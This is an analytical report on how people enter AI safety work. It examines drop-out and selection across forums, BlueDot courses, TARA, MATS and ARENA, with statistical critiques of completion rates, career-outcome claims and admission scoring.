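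The 90-9-1 rule is a poor benchmark for an AI safety forum. If 3 per cent of readers post, the forum may be doing better or worse than similar sites, depending on whether the count covers a month or a lifetime and whether it includes one-line comments. Contributors also differ in how much they write. Ten new authors who each write one post may add less to a field than one who writes thirty, so a count of first-time authors should be reported with a count of repeat authors.

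### The first answer on Stack Overflow

Wikipedia's four steps end with a first edit. *From Asking to Answering* (Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues, 2020) studies a later transition, when Stack Overflow users go from asking questions to answering them. This is closer to the move from learning about AI safety to producing something useful to others.

Bachschi and colleagues analysed about 45 million questions and answers posted up to July 2019, concentrating on the 1.19 million users with at least five posts, whom they called active. Of these, 31.5 per cent had never answered a question. Newer users had had less time to do so, which is the right-censoring problem again, but the researchers also compared users over their first two years after registration. The share who answered within that time had been falling, and was about half among people who joined from 2014 onwards.

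Most users who answered once went on to answer again, which Bachschi and colleagues took as a sign that the first answer is a hurdle. They also shuffled the order of each user's posts at random 100 times and found that users had asked more questions before their first answer than in the shuffled histories.

The five-post minimum weakens the argument from repeat answers. People who posted a single answer are in the data only if they also asked at least four questions, so the rule removes many of those who tried once and gave up. The pattern would also appear without any hurdle if some people like answering questions and others do not.

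In *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made*, Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen (2009) found evidence for that second explanation. Wikipedia's most committed editors and everyone else did significantly different amounts of work from their first day. The committed editors began intensely, slowed down a little and then stayed fairly active. If AI safety authors are like this, a programme that takes credit for its most productive alumni may mainly have been good at attracting them. Panciera and colleagues nonetheless proposed tailoring newcomers' first experience of the site to make use of their early energy.

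Some evidence suggests that contributors also differ in character. In a survey experiment, Fiers, Shaw and Hargittai gave US internet users some unexpected money and let them pass part of it anonymously to a stranger. People who had posted some kind of content online gave away more on average. The link held for answering questions and contributing to encyclopedias, but not for every kind of posting.

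#### Poor receptions and crowded topics

Newcomers to any forum may worry that others will harshly criticise their first post. Bachschi and colleagues grouped users by the programming language or tool they asked about most, and measured each community's hostility by the share of its votes that were negative. Among the largest communities, that share ranged from 5 per cent for .net to 19 per cent for PHP.

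The effect was small. The regression for all active users implies that moving from the friendliest of these communities to the harshest lowers the odds of ever posting an answer by about 5 per cent, other things equal. In the smaller sample where the researchers could guess gender and location, the effect was not statistically significant. The results on speed also conflict. The paper's summary links negativity to later first answers, but in the full regression, which controls for other differences, users in harsher communities asked fewer questions before answering.

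A bad reception could still do harm. The study measured a community's general mood, not what happened to each newcomer, and the five-post minimum again leaves out anyone who received a harsh reply early on and never returned. To measure the effect of a reception, researchers would need to follow all first-time authors, including those who posted only once, and compare similar posts that happened to get better or worse replies.

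Community size had a clearer effect. Users in larger communities were less likely to answer, and those who did took longer to start. Bachschi and colleagues suggest that somebody else usually answers first, and that people in a large community rarely meet the same person twice. The same could happen on an AI safety forum, where a beginner with a sound but modest point may find that a well-known researcher has already made it. Small reading groups might then produce more first posts than a large forum, although an observational study cannot show whether small communities encourage answers or attract people who would have answered anyway.

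Women on Stack Overflow had about 52 per cent lower odds of ever answering a question than similar men. If 70 per cent of the men had answered, this would mean that about 53 per cent of the women had, not the 34 per cent implied by a 52 per cent lower probability. The estimate relies on software that guessed gender from users' names, and only for users who had given a location. In surveys the researchers cite, many users said they hesitated to take part because they felt they lacked the expertise, which could explain more directly why at least some never answered.

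These data predate the chatbots that now answer many programming questions, so the rates may be out of date. Fewer people may ask in public today, and those who still do may differ from the users of 2019.

### Trials of help for new editors

Researchers have run several experiments on Wikipedia to see whether help keeps newcomers editing, with mixed results.

The Teahouse is a Wikipedia page where experienced editors answer beginners' questions. In a controlled experiment published in 2018, Morgan and Halfaker found that new editors who were invited to it were more likely to keep editing than those who weren't. The difference held in both the short and long term, and for both less active and more active newcomers.

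The Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial designed like a game, did less well. Narayan and colleagues reported in 2017 that players they surveyed were very positive about it. They then ran a large field experiment, inviting some newcomers to play. Neither the invitation nor the tutorial changed how much people contributed over the following 180 days. Organisers of AI safety courses often quote participants' ratings, but this result is a good reason not to treat high ratings as evidence that more people will go on to do research.

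In a third trial, on German-language Wikipedia, volunteers gave symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers. The awards raised the share who stayed active by about 7 percentage points, or about 4 points when counting only edits to articles. Some of the extra activity was therefore elsewhere, such as on discussion pages and the newcomers' own profiles. The smaller figure better measures what the awards did for the encyclopedia. Similarly, an AI safety forum that rewards new members might get more comments without getting more research.

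Help for people who have already started also has limited reach. Hargittai and Shaw wrote in 2015 that the Wikimedia Foundation's campaigns to retain new women editors had not led to vast changes, and argued that the strongest barriers probably come before the first edit.

The Teahouse and the tutorial differ in many ways, so their results do not prove that contact with people works better than instruction, but the difference in results is worth following up. In a proposal similar to the Teahouse, Bachschi and colleagues suggest that an experienced user invite a beginner to answer a particular question and promise to edit the first attempt. They also suggest encouraging newcomers to add a second solution to a question that already has an answer, since there is no race to be first. On an AI safety forum, the equivalents would be promising to edit someone's first draft and inviting them to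 check or explain a published result.

A trial of such a scheme would need about 1,400 newcomers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent in the share who post again. Wikipedia has enough newcomers to fill those groups quickly. A forum with a few hundred first-time authors a year could reliably detect only much larger effects, unless it ran the trial for years or joined with other forums.

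### LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

Three websites host much of the public discussion of AI safety. Anyone who makes an account can post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so contributing there is mainly the author's own decision. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for more technical work, is open to all readers, but only members can post directly. An outsider's LessWrong post can be selected for promotion to it.

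The Wikipedia steps also apply to these sites, with three additions. People have to open an account before they can write anything, and many comment before they publish a post. The third addition is a second post, which distinguishes people who keep writing from those who stop after one. The full sequence is hearing of the forum, reading it, knowing that newcomers may write there, opening an account, commenting, publishing a first post and publishing a second.

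A forum's own records cover only the later steps, such as how many accounts have commented or posted and how many first-time authors returned within, say, a year. Visitor statistics give a rough count of readers, but, as on Wikipedia, they count devices rather than people. They also include people who arrive from a search engine, read one paragraph and leave. Neither source can measure how many people have never heard of the site, or how many regular readers think it isn't meant for them. Measuring that requires a survey of a wider population.

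The three sites also share many readers and authors. A person who reads LessWrong but posts on the EA Forum looks like a non-contributor on LessWrong and like an author with no reading history on the EA Forum. In Fuchs's interviews, people neglected Pinterest because they preferred another platform, which suggests that splitting activity between sites in this way could be common. If so, adding up the drop-outs from each forum would exaggerate the total loss.

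#### Barriers to a first post

The 2026 EA Forum overview of the whole route lists technical language as one suspected reason people drop out. This is plausible, since internet skill predicted participation at every step on Wikipedia and Pinterest, and newcomers to AI safety have to learn both a technical subject and a community's private vocabulary. But some of this difficulty is part of the work. A reader who cannot follow a discussion of interpretability because it uses linear algebra needs to learn linear algebra, and forums probably lose few capable researchers this way who would not have struggled later. Forums can easily help readers who are confused by abbreviations and references to old posts by providing a glossary.

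Fear of a poor reception is harder to judge. On Stack Overflow the general level of negativity made little difference, but answers there are usually short, while a first post on an AI safety forum may contain an idea the author has worked on for months. LessWrong and the EA Forum both have quick takes, a less formal format for short or half-formed thoughts. The EA Forum has also held Draft Amnesty Weeks to encourage people to publish drafts they would otherwise leave unfinished. These measures probably increase the number of people who post something, but as the German awards show, that doesn't necessarily mean more people will later write something substantial.

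Moderators on both forums check contributions from new users and may reject some, partly to keep out spam and text written by language models. Any count of people who never post should therefore separate those who never submitted anything from those whose submissions moderators rejected. Strict moderation may also help keep experienced researchers reading, which is part of why posting there is worthwhile for beginners. Looser moderation could turn more readers into authors but make the forums less useful to beginners who want to be noticed.

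Being noticed matters because the later stages depend on other people's decisions. The original pipeline ends when a user contributes. In *Literature on Inequality and Discrimination in the Gig Economy*, Floor Fiers extended it to eleven stages to cover people who look for paid work online, who must also attract attention, be hired and be paid. Fiers reviewed 39 studies and found that most looked at hiring and payment, few at the early stages, and hardly any at several stages together. Data on AI safety is similarly divided between forum statistics on the early stages and programmes' alumni figures on the later ones.

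### A step towards research, or a substitute for it

Writing a forum post gives someone new to research practice in stating a claim and defending it against strangers. The post can also serve as evidence of ability, which matters because MATS in effect expects applicants to have produced some research already. For someone without a supervisor or a university library, a careful post reporting a repeat of a published experiment may be the easiest way to meet that standard.

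Posting can also take time away from harder work, such as running experiments. A post brings comments within hours, while a paper takes far longer and may attract less attention. Stack Overflow may show a similar pattern. An earlier study cited by Bachschi and colleagues found that people who asked many questions in one period were more likely to leave the site than to start answering. But asking and answering are different skills, and many of those who left had presumably just solved their problem.

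They also cite a finding that activity on Stack Overflow falls significantly after a user starts a new job. Some users may have been answering questions to impress employers, and others may have less time. A count of people who stop posting therefore includes some who have found work. An AI safety author who stops posting after two posts may have lost interest or joined a company that does not let staff discuss their work.

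None of the studies of Wikipedia, Pinterest or Stack Overflow followed contributors into research careers, so they can't show which effect is larger. A forum could start to answer this by matching its accounts, with users' consent, to author names on later papers and preprints. Because established researchers also post on forums, the study would need to start with people who had no publications when they first posted, follow them for several years, and compare them with readers of similar background who never posted.

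Even then, the people who post would probably be the more ambitious ones. An experiment could avoid this bias by choosing half of a group of promising first-time authors at random and giving them a few months of help turning their post into a preprint. If many more of the authors who got help published, that would suggest a lack of help after the first post was holding people back. If both halves published at the same rate, encouraging more people to post probably wouldn't produce more research on its own.

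## Introductory courses: who finishes and what they do next

Course organisers can record who applied, who came each week and who handed in a project. The most detailed figures come from BlueDot Impact, whose *About us* page lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024, and a total of more than 10,000 by late 2026. BlueDot published its best data on drop-out in 2024, when Adam Jones, a staff member, reviewed two rounds of its alignment course, which teaches the technical side of AI safety.

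### From application to finished project

In the round that ran from June to October 2024, participants first did weekly readings and exercises and discussed them in small online groups with a facilitator. They then had about five weeks for an independent project of roughly 20 hours.

Advertising costs give a rough idea of how many people were lost before the course began. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that on LinkedIn, BlueDot paid £1.67 per click, £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted application. That is about 45 clicks per application and three applications per accepted participant. On Twitter, it took nearly 700 clicks to get one application. Many of the people who clicked were probably only curious, so it makes more sense to measure drop-out from acceptance onwards.

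The table compares this round with two earlier ones, using figures from Jones's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024). The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last session before the projects | 44% | 74% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a project judged high quality | not given | 15% | 28% |
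| Projects submitted per 100 people at that last session | 39 | 49 | 75 |

The 44 per cent is an estimate, because BlueDot kept poor attendance records in 2023. The two reviews also give different figures for March 2024, 74 per cent in the earlier one and 71 per cent in the later.

In June 2024, attendance at session 8, the last before the projects, was lower than at the equivalent session in March. Jones thought this was probably because BlueDot had added a week of material. Attendance in the project phase was higher than in March, when it had barely changed between the last two learning sessions (75 and 74 per cent), then dropped to 54 per cent at the first project session and 39 per cent at the last. Some people who missed these sessions had not given up, but met their facilitator alone or preferred to spend the time on their project.

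BlueDot had also moved people into new groups at the start of the March projects, often with a new meeting time. Participants disliked this, and one facilitator reported that the new groups were less engaged and lost more people. For the June round, BlueDot made several changes:

- it kept people in the same group throughout
- it provided templates for the project proposal and the final write-up
- facilitators asked people to set goals and checked their progress
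- participants had clearer duties to comment on each other's work
- BlueDot showed them good projects from earlier rounds

Attendance at the project sessions improved, and Jones thinks these changes might be the reason but is uncertain. BlueDot introduced them all in the same round, so its figures can't show which of them mattered, if any did. There is a little separate evidence for keeping groups together. BlueDot had already done this on its AI governance course, where an initial analysis suggested that more people continued into the project phase.

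The participants may also have differed, as BlueDot used completely new adverts for the June round, which could have attracted people more likely to finish. The extra week may have led some people to quit before the project rather than during it. Those earlier departures could explain part of the improvement in the table's last row, but not the rise from 36 to 50 per cent, because that figure is a share of all participants.

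The rise in quality is less certain than the rise in submissions. Judges rated 56 per cent of the June projects as high quality, up from 42 per cent in March, but the judges had also changed. Staff, facilitators and personal contacts had marked the earlier projects, whereas BlueDot recruited the June judges through a public advert and a short test. According to Jones, most participants had improved only from "poor" to "okay" in research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones.

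#### Why participants stop

The reviews contain many complaints but few direct accounts of why people left. Some participants found the week on interpretability too difficult, and some said the readings took much longer than BlueDot had estimated. During the projects, people got stuck on programming problems, and several of BlueDot's suggested ideas would have taken a beginner more than the 20 hours available.

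Participants who drop out can also cause others to drop out. Some discussion groups became so small that BlueDot disbanded them, and the remaining members had to join another group or meet at a different time. Some of these members told BlueDot that this was frustrating.

In March 2024, only 3 per cent of responses to BlueDot's feedback survey mentioned the intensity of the course or inaccurate reading times. BlueDot had sent the survey to everyone it accepted, but people who dropped out early were probably the least likely to reply, so the low figure is poor evidence that the workload rarely makes people leave.

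### A randomised test of feedback

In June 2024, BlueDot's central team had time to comment on only about half of the project proposals, so it chose 41 of the 81 at random. Every participant still got comments from their group and facilitator. BlueDot Impact's *Is proposal feedback helpful?* gives the results.

| | With staff feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| High-quality project | 49% | 60% |
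| Average score for communication (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Average score for research quality (out of 5) | 2.9 | 3.2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. BlueDot describes the second row as a share of submitted projects, but the percentages work out to whole numbers of projects only if they are shares of all proposals (20 of 41 and 24 of 40).

BlueDot had expected feedback to help at least a little, and concluded that it should either stop giving it or change it substantially. This is a reasonable decision about staff time, but 81 proposals are too few to show that feedback has no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in submissions runs from about minus 24 to plus 10 percentage points, so the comments could have helped a worthwhile number of people to finish, or discouraged even more.

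The result is also a reason for caution about the other changes. Like feedback, templates and weekly goals sound helpful, but BlueDot did not test them in the same way.

The test also suggests when people stopped. Of the 81 people in it, 66 submitted a project. Only half of all participants did so, which means at least 66 did not, and only 15 of those were in the test. Most of the others had probably given up, or fallen well behind, before they had a proposal, so better comments on proposals could not have helped them. Helping people choose a project before the learning phase ends might do more to raise the completion rate. BlueDot had tried this in March 2024 with an exercise in the final week, and thought it had improved attendance.

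### Project sprints in 2026

BlueDot has since made the project a separate course with its own application. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* page describes 25 hours of project work, with a weekly meeting of about eight participants and an expert. BlueDot gives priority to graduates of its Technical AI Safety course. Participants finish by publishing a blog post about their work.

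One participant in the five-week January 2026 sprint took an existing method for detecting high-stakes conversations from a language model's internal activity and tested it on data they had translated into Indonesian. Without retraining, the method worked almost as well as in English. BlueDot Impact published an excerpt on its blog with a link to the full project. The project counts as authored research only if the definition includes blog posts and online reports as well as preprints and papers.

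BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists about a dozen posts that appear to be participants' projects. There is no review of how many people finished among these posts or, judging by their titles, among BlueDot's later posts up to November 2026. The published projects can't be used to estimate the completion rate, because BlueDot features the best ones.

Even if BlueDot published a completion rate for the sprint, it would not be comparable with the 50 per cent rate from June 2024, because it would leave out everyone who took the main course but never joined a sprint.

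AI has also changed how participants do their projects. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells participants to leave all their coding to AI because they don't have enough time to do it themselves. This should help with the programming problems that held people up in 2024, so more participants may now finish. It also makes a working project weaker evidence that its author can program.

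Not everyone needs to do a project. BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* recommends one to most people who can code, because employers told BlueDot that an excellent project is among the strongest signals in an application. But it advises people with a strong portfolio to apply for jobs first. An experienced engineer who leaves a course before the project and takes a research job would count as a drop-out in the course's figures.

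### Completion rates on other courses

BlueDot's 50 per cent completion rate looks excellent beside the usual comparison, large online courses that anyone can join. Jones cites completion rates of 2 to 15 per cent for eight-week courses and 1 to 8 per cent for twelve-week ones, and notes that newer studies suggest the rates fell between 2012 and 2019.

Part of the difference comes from who is counted. Open courses count people who sign up with a few clicks and never return, while BlueDot counts only the applicants it accepted. It accepted about a third of the people who applied through its LinkedIn adverts in June 2024. If half of those accepted submitted a project, that was about 17 per cent of the applicants, only just above the range for eight-week open courses. This comparison is slightly unfair to BlueDot, since the rejected applicants never had a chance to finish.

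Courses with fixed dates are a fairer benchmark. Ruzuku, an online course host, reported in 2026 that students had completed 53.4 per cent of 337,700 enrolments in scheduled courses. Completion was also higher in courses with discussions attached to the lessons (50.9 per cent) than in those without (37.3 per cent). Ruzuku warns that such records can't show why students finish, and teachers who add discussions may also put more effort into the rest of the course. AIS Collab Germany ran AI safety discussion groups with readings and optional projects in 2023 and 2024, and about half of its participants stayed engaged throughout. BlueDot's results therefore look normal to good for a scheduled group course.

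#### TARA and the refundable bond

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course in Australia, kept far more of its participants. The organisers accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 of those 21 finished. The course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025 for people who could not leave a job or degree to study full time. Participants met in person on 14 Saturdays, from 9:30 to 5, and worked in pairs through part of ARENA's teaching material, with help from a remote teaching assistant. They spent the last three weeks on a project.

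Everyone paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars at the start. Participants who attended at least 10 sessions and completed a project got 165 dollars back, and the rest lost the bond.

Other courses could copy TARA's bond at little cost, but TARA's results don't show that the bond kept people there. The participants also met face to face, had a partner each week, and had agreed to give up their Saturdays for three months. The bond may have put off applicants who doubted they would finish, which would raise the completion rate without retaining anyone who would otherwise have left. It might also exclude people who couldn't spare the money. With only 21 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the completion rate is wide, from about 71 to 97 per cent.

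A larger course could test the idea by accepting people first and then choosing at random who pays a bond. It would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 50 to 65 per cent. BlueDot could easily recruit that many, but TARA would need about 16 rounds of its 2025 size.

TARA's organisers also asked the 19 finishers how likely they would have been to complete ARENA's curriculum on their own. The average answer was 42 per cent, and nine people answered 30 per cent or lower. If they were right, the course roughly doubled the number who completed this kind of training. But they had just finished a course they enjoyed, which may have biased their estimates.

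By the time the organisers reported, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme, three had found part-time AI safety roles, and one was turning a project into a paper about removing knowledge of bioweapons from language models. These results are encouraging for such a small group, although it was too soon to expect many publications.

### The careers of the 2022 cohort

The most detailed evidence on what people do after an introductory course comes from BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. About two years later, its staff searched online for all 342, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work on AI safety. They also sent alumni a survey in January 2024.

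BlueDot estimated from the original applications that 18 people (5 per cent) were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. By 2024, 123 people were working on it roughly full time (36 per cent, though BlueDot reports 37). BlueDot then divided the additional 105 people into two groups.

Twenty of the people who took BlueDot's course and went on to work in AI safety had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. Some had planned a different career and others had no plan. BlueDot compared their applications with their survey answers and what they had done since, and concluded that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course. By the end of its article, BlueDot makes this claim about all 20.

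The other 85 already wanted to work in the field and had some idea of how to enter it. BlueDot credits the course with accelerating their careers by helping them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them.

Only the 20 would be counterfactual researchers, and only if they do research. They make up about 6 per cent of the people offered a place and 16 per cent of the 123. 80,000 Hours assumed a more cautious 10 per cent when it roughly estimated how many careers BlueDot's courses had caused.

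BlueDot compared the same people before and after the course, with no control group, so it could not separate the effect of the course from other changes over those two years. The field was growing, and many of these people had applied because they already hoped to enter it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) quotes Jamie Bernardi, one of the two people who ran the 2022 course, as saying that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

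The 108 applicants who received no offer would have been an obvious comparison group. If 20 per cent of them had also been working in AI safety by 2024, the course could account for at most 16 percentage points of the 31-point rise that BlueDot observed. Some of those 16 points would probably be there because BlueDot chose the more promising applicants.

The study also cannot compare people who finished the course with people who dropped out, because facilitators rarely recorded attendance in 2022. The 123 may therefore include people who accepted a place and hardly came.

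BlueDot's definition of working on AI safety covers any roughly full-time work motivated by AI safety, which could include policy, operations or teaching another introductory course. It would exclude a doctoral student in another subject who posted a preprint on AI safety in their spare time. BlueDot did not count papers, preprints or forum posts, so the study does not show what share of people who took the course went on to author research.

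### The claim that 25 per cent find roles

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates get an "impactful role" within six months, but does not define the term where it makes this claim. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes, also found no explanation of how many graduates the figure covers or how BlueDot obtained it.

The 25 per cent figure is ambiguous because "graduate" is not defined. If June 2024's completion rates still held, it would represent about 17 per cent of participants if graduates only had to reach the end of the learning phase, or about 12 per cent if they also had to submit a project. It is also unclear whether BlueDot includes people who already had an impactful role when they applied and moved to another.

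BlueDot Impact's totals do not settle whether 25 per cent of its graduates find roles. In a 2025 job advert, BlueDot wrote that about 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 trainees, or 20 per cent, worked in "high-impact jobs". Its current sprint page lists more than 10,000 trainees, with only "100s now working on making AI go well". If even half of those 10,000 had graduated and a quarter of the graduates had found roles, about 1,250 people would be in those roles, more than "100s" suggests. BlueDot may be using a stricter definition on the sprint page, or the 25 per cent may apply only to recent courses.

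Recent courses are also more selective. In 2022 BlueDot Impact offered places to 76 per cent of applicants. In April 2026 it wrote that it was rejecting more than half of applicants to its introductory AGI Strategy course and about 75 per cent of those to its Frontier AI Governance course. It wanted people who were already applying for roles, going to events or building things, and told prospective applicants to ask themselves whether they would act on the course within six months. If a course selects people already looking for a job in the field, many of its graduates should find one within six months, whatever it teaches.

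This selectivity may well be a sensible use of places, but it makes a comparison group more important. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group for its career outcomes, and proposes comparing people who only just got in with those who narrowly missed a place. Many of the programmes are too small to do this alone, but BlueDot is large enough. It would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 25 per cent, and it has trained roughly 5,000 people since the start of 2025. Its staff could look up the careers of rejected applicants much as they did for the 2022 cohort, and count publications at the same time.

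## Applying to research programmes: rejection and limited places

BlueDot lost about half of its June 2024 participants after accepting them. More advanced programmes lose most people earlier, when they choose whom to admit. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, which ran in May and June 2026. It says in one place that it made 30 offers and in another that it accepted 35 people, eight of whom could not attend. Either way, more than 530 applicants did not get a place. Of those accepted, at most eight did not attend, 27 started and 26 finished. Some of the 530 may have dropped out by skipping the coding test or the interview, but rejection probably accounts for most of the loss.

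### The MATS round of summer 2026

MATS's summer 2026 round shows in more detail where applicants drop out. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then scored the rest against set criteria. Most of those who went forward had the highest scores. They applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted to work with. The counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

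| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 40% |
| Got a test, interview or other response from a mentor | 519 | 65% |
| On at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

MATS made offers to 5.7 per cent of applicants. Central scoring removed 1,187 people, more than half of those who missed out, and mentors passed over another 615. The remaining 63 made a mentor's list but went on a waiting list.

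The table does not separate people who withdrew, so some of the 1,187 may have given up. There is a little evidence that most people persist once a mentor is interested. One group of mentors, from Anthropic and OpenAI, sent a five-hour take-home test to at most 112 applicants, and about 87 completed it, according to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*

These figures need some caution. They come from *MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026), a working analysis hosted on a website that is not MATS's own. An anonymous analyst wrote it from application records for five rounds, to help plan the next one. The main numbers fit MATS's public statements. MATS announced 120 fellows for the summer, close to the 126 offers, and tells applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 per cent of them. But the analyst's written summaries sometimes disagree with the tables beside them, and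 the tables are safer to rely on.

### More applicants for each place

MATS received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026 (including seven duplicates). The two winter rounds between those summers drew 878 and 1,296, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows for that round. From summer 2025 to summer 2026, applications rose by 52 per cent and planned places by 22 per cent.

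Some of the extra applicants may have been less committed. For summer 2026, MATS shortened its first form so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded that one applicant in the previous round spent four hours on the general form and 13 more hours on forms for particular mentors. If the earlier counts include only people who completed both parts, they leave out the casual applicants whom the 2026 count includes, and interest grew less than the counts suggest.

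MATS has few places even though more people offer to mentor than it takes on. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept 80. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and MATS used 57. It chooses mentors partly on what experts think of their research, so it would not have wanted all of them. It also has to pay for each fellow, which in summer 2026 meant a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS has since added an autumn round, which makes three a year.

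Competition rose faster at ARENA. Its fifth, sixth and seventh courses had roughly 30 places each and received about 330, 280 and 370 applications. ARENA selected 34 of the 370 applicants for the seventh course (9 per cent) and 35 of the 571 for the eighth (6 per cent). Not all the places go to newcomers. Eight of the 26 people who finished the eighth course came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and six had secured full-time jobs in the field before the course began.

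Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship similar to MATS, accepts about 3 per cent of applicants and estimates that comparable programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent. A Pivotal staff member, commenting under the organisation's guide for applicants, *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed largely constant for about two years because places had grown along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The guess roughly fits MATS, which took 98 fellows from 1,454 applications (6.7 per cent), but not ARENA.

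SPAR, which is part-time and remote, is easier to get into. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects, 20 per cent of those who applied to three to five, and 33 per cent of those who applied to six to ten, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. The extra attempts alone could explain the difference. If every application had an independent 7 per cent chance, someone who applied to two projects would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, and someone who applied to six would have about a 35 per cent chance. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, so some applicants probably missed out because of which projects they chose.

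Acceptance rates are harder to find for two other well-known programmes. Anthropic started its fellowship with a pilot of 10 to 15 places. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper in 13 weeks. These figures show that the programmes are small, but calculating their acceptance rates would also require the number of applicants.

### How well selection predicts performance

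If programmes could reliably pick the people who would do the best research, a 6 per cent acceptance rate might do the field little harm. To test whether they can, the MATS analyst compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows.

#### The coding test

In the three rounds before summer 2026, many applicants to MATS took CodeSignal's commercial coding test. The scores predicted admission fairly well: a randomly chosen applicant who was admitted outscored a randomly chosen one who was not 70 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the round. But among the fellows, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 for the three rounds. Pooling them gives about −0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.06, so any positive link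 among fellows must be very weak.

The analyst concluded that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who got in. If MATS scored applicants out of 10 for coding and for research, and admitted everyone with a total of at least 12, a fellow with 4 for coding would need at least 8 for research. The weak coders among the fellows would all be strong researchers, so their ratings could match those of the strong coders even if both skills mattered. The test may therefore be useful for ruling out weak applicants without predicting which fellows will do best. According to its current admissions page, MATS still gives a three-to-five-hour coding assessment to main-track applicants who get far enough.

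*A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, reports a similar result in medicine. It compared application data with the later performance of trainees at five emergency medicine programmes in hospitals, and the factors used in selection did not correlate with performance. These trainees had also all passed selection.

#### The whole application

Other parts of the application help a little in predicting mentors' ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, relevant experience and, for the two later rounds, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variance in mentors' ratings in the three rounds. The analyst summarises this as under 25 per cent, which is true only of the first round.

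However, the calculation for each round included only 55 to 67 fellows, and the later models seem to have used about nine measures. With so few people, nine random measures would appear to explain around 15 per cent of the variation in ratings. The standard correction lowers the two higher figures to about 23 and 12 per cent and the first almost to zero. "At most about a quarter" is therefore a fair reading. Even explaining a quarter would reduce the typical error in predicting a fellow's rating by only about 13 per cent.

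The ratings are an imperfect measure of performance too. Mentors scored fellows separately on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four scores were correlated, which suggests that mentors mostly recorded one overall impression. A fellow's rating also depends on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor got on, and MATS could not have judged either from an application.

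Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record were the most consistent predictor of both ratings and later publications. This gives MATS a good reason to favour people who have already published. It also means that people who most need a supervised project to produce a first paper are less likely to get a place.

#### The 2026 score

For summer 2026, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's group with a central score. On the main track, which covers experiments on AI models, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The score somewhat predicted whom mentors would choose. Among the 791 people on this track whose applications reached mentors, those on a mentor's list outscored those on no mentor's list in about 68 per cent of pairings, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* Across all 1,683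 applicants to the track the figure was 82 per cent, but this is partly circular, since low scorers rarely reached a mentor who could choose them.

Mentors had not yet rated the 2026 fellows when the analyst was writing. The nearest substitute was the five-hour test from Anthropic and OpenAI, which MATS did not help design. Among the 87 people who completed it, MATS's score correlated only 0.05 with their test results (95 per cent confidence interval −0.17 to +0.26). All 87 had already done well in selection, so this comparison has the same weakness as the coding-test comparison.

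The analyst nonetheless proposed a strict cut-off for future rounds, at around the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach mentors, arguing that mentors hardly ever choose anyone below it. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Mentors ranked 19 per cent of the people in the lowest tenth, 7 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, compared with 38 per cent in the highest. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have excluded 32 of the 130 people mentors ranked. Some of the 32 had probably reached mentors by a special route, so MATS could avoid part of this loss by keeping those routes open.

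### Capable people among the rejected

The 63 people on the waiting list are the clearest cases of applicants kept out by limited places. Each was on at least one mentor's list, but MATS ran out of places before reaching them, although it may have offered some a place later when others declined. There were half as many people on the waiting list as received offers.

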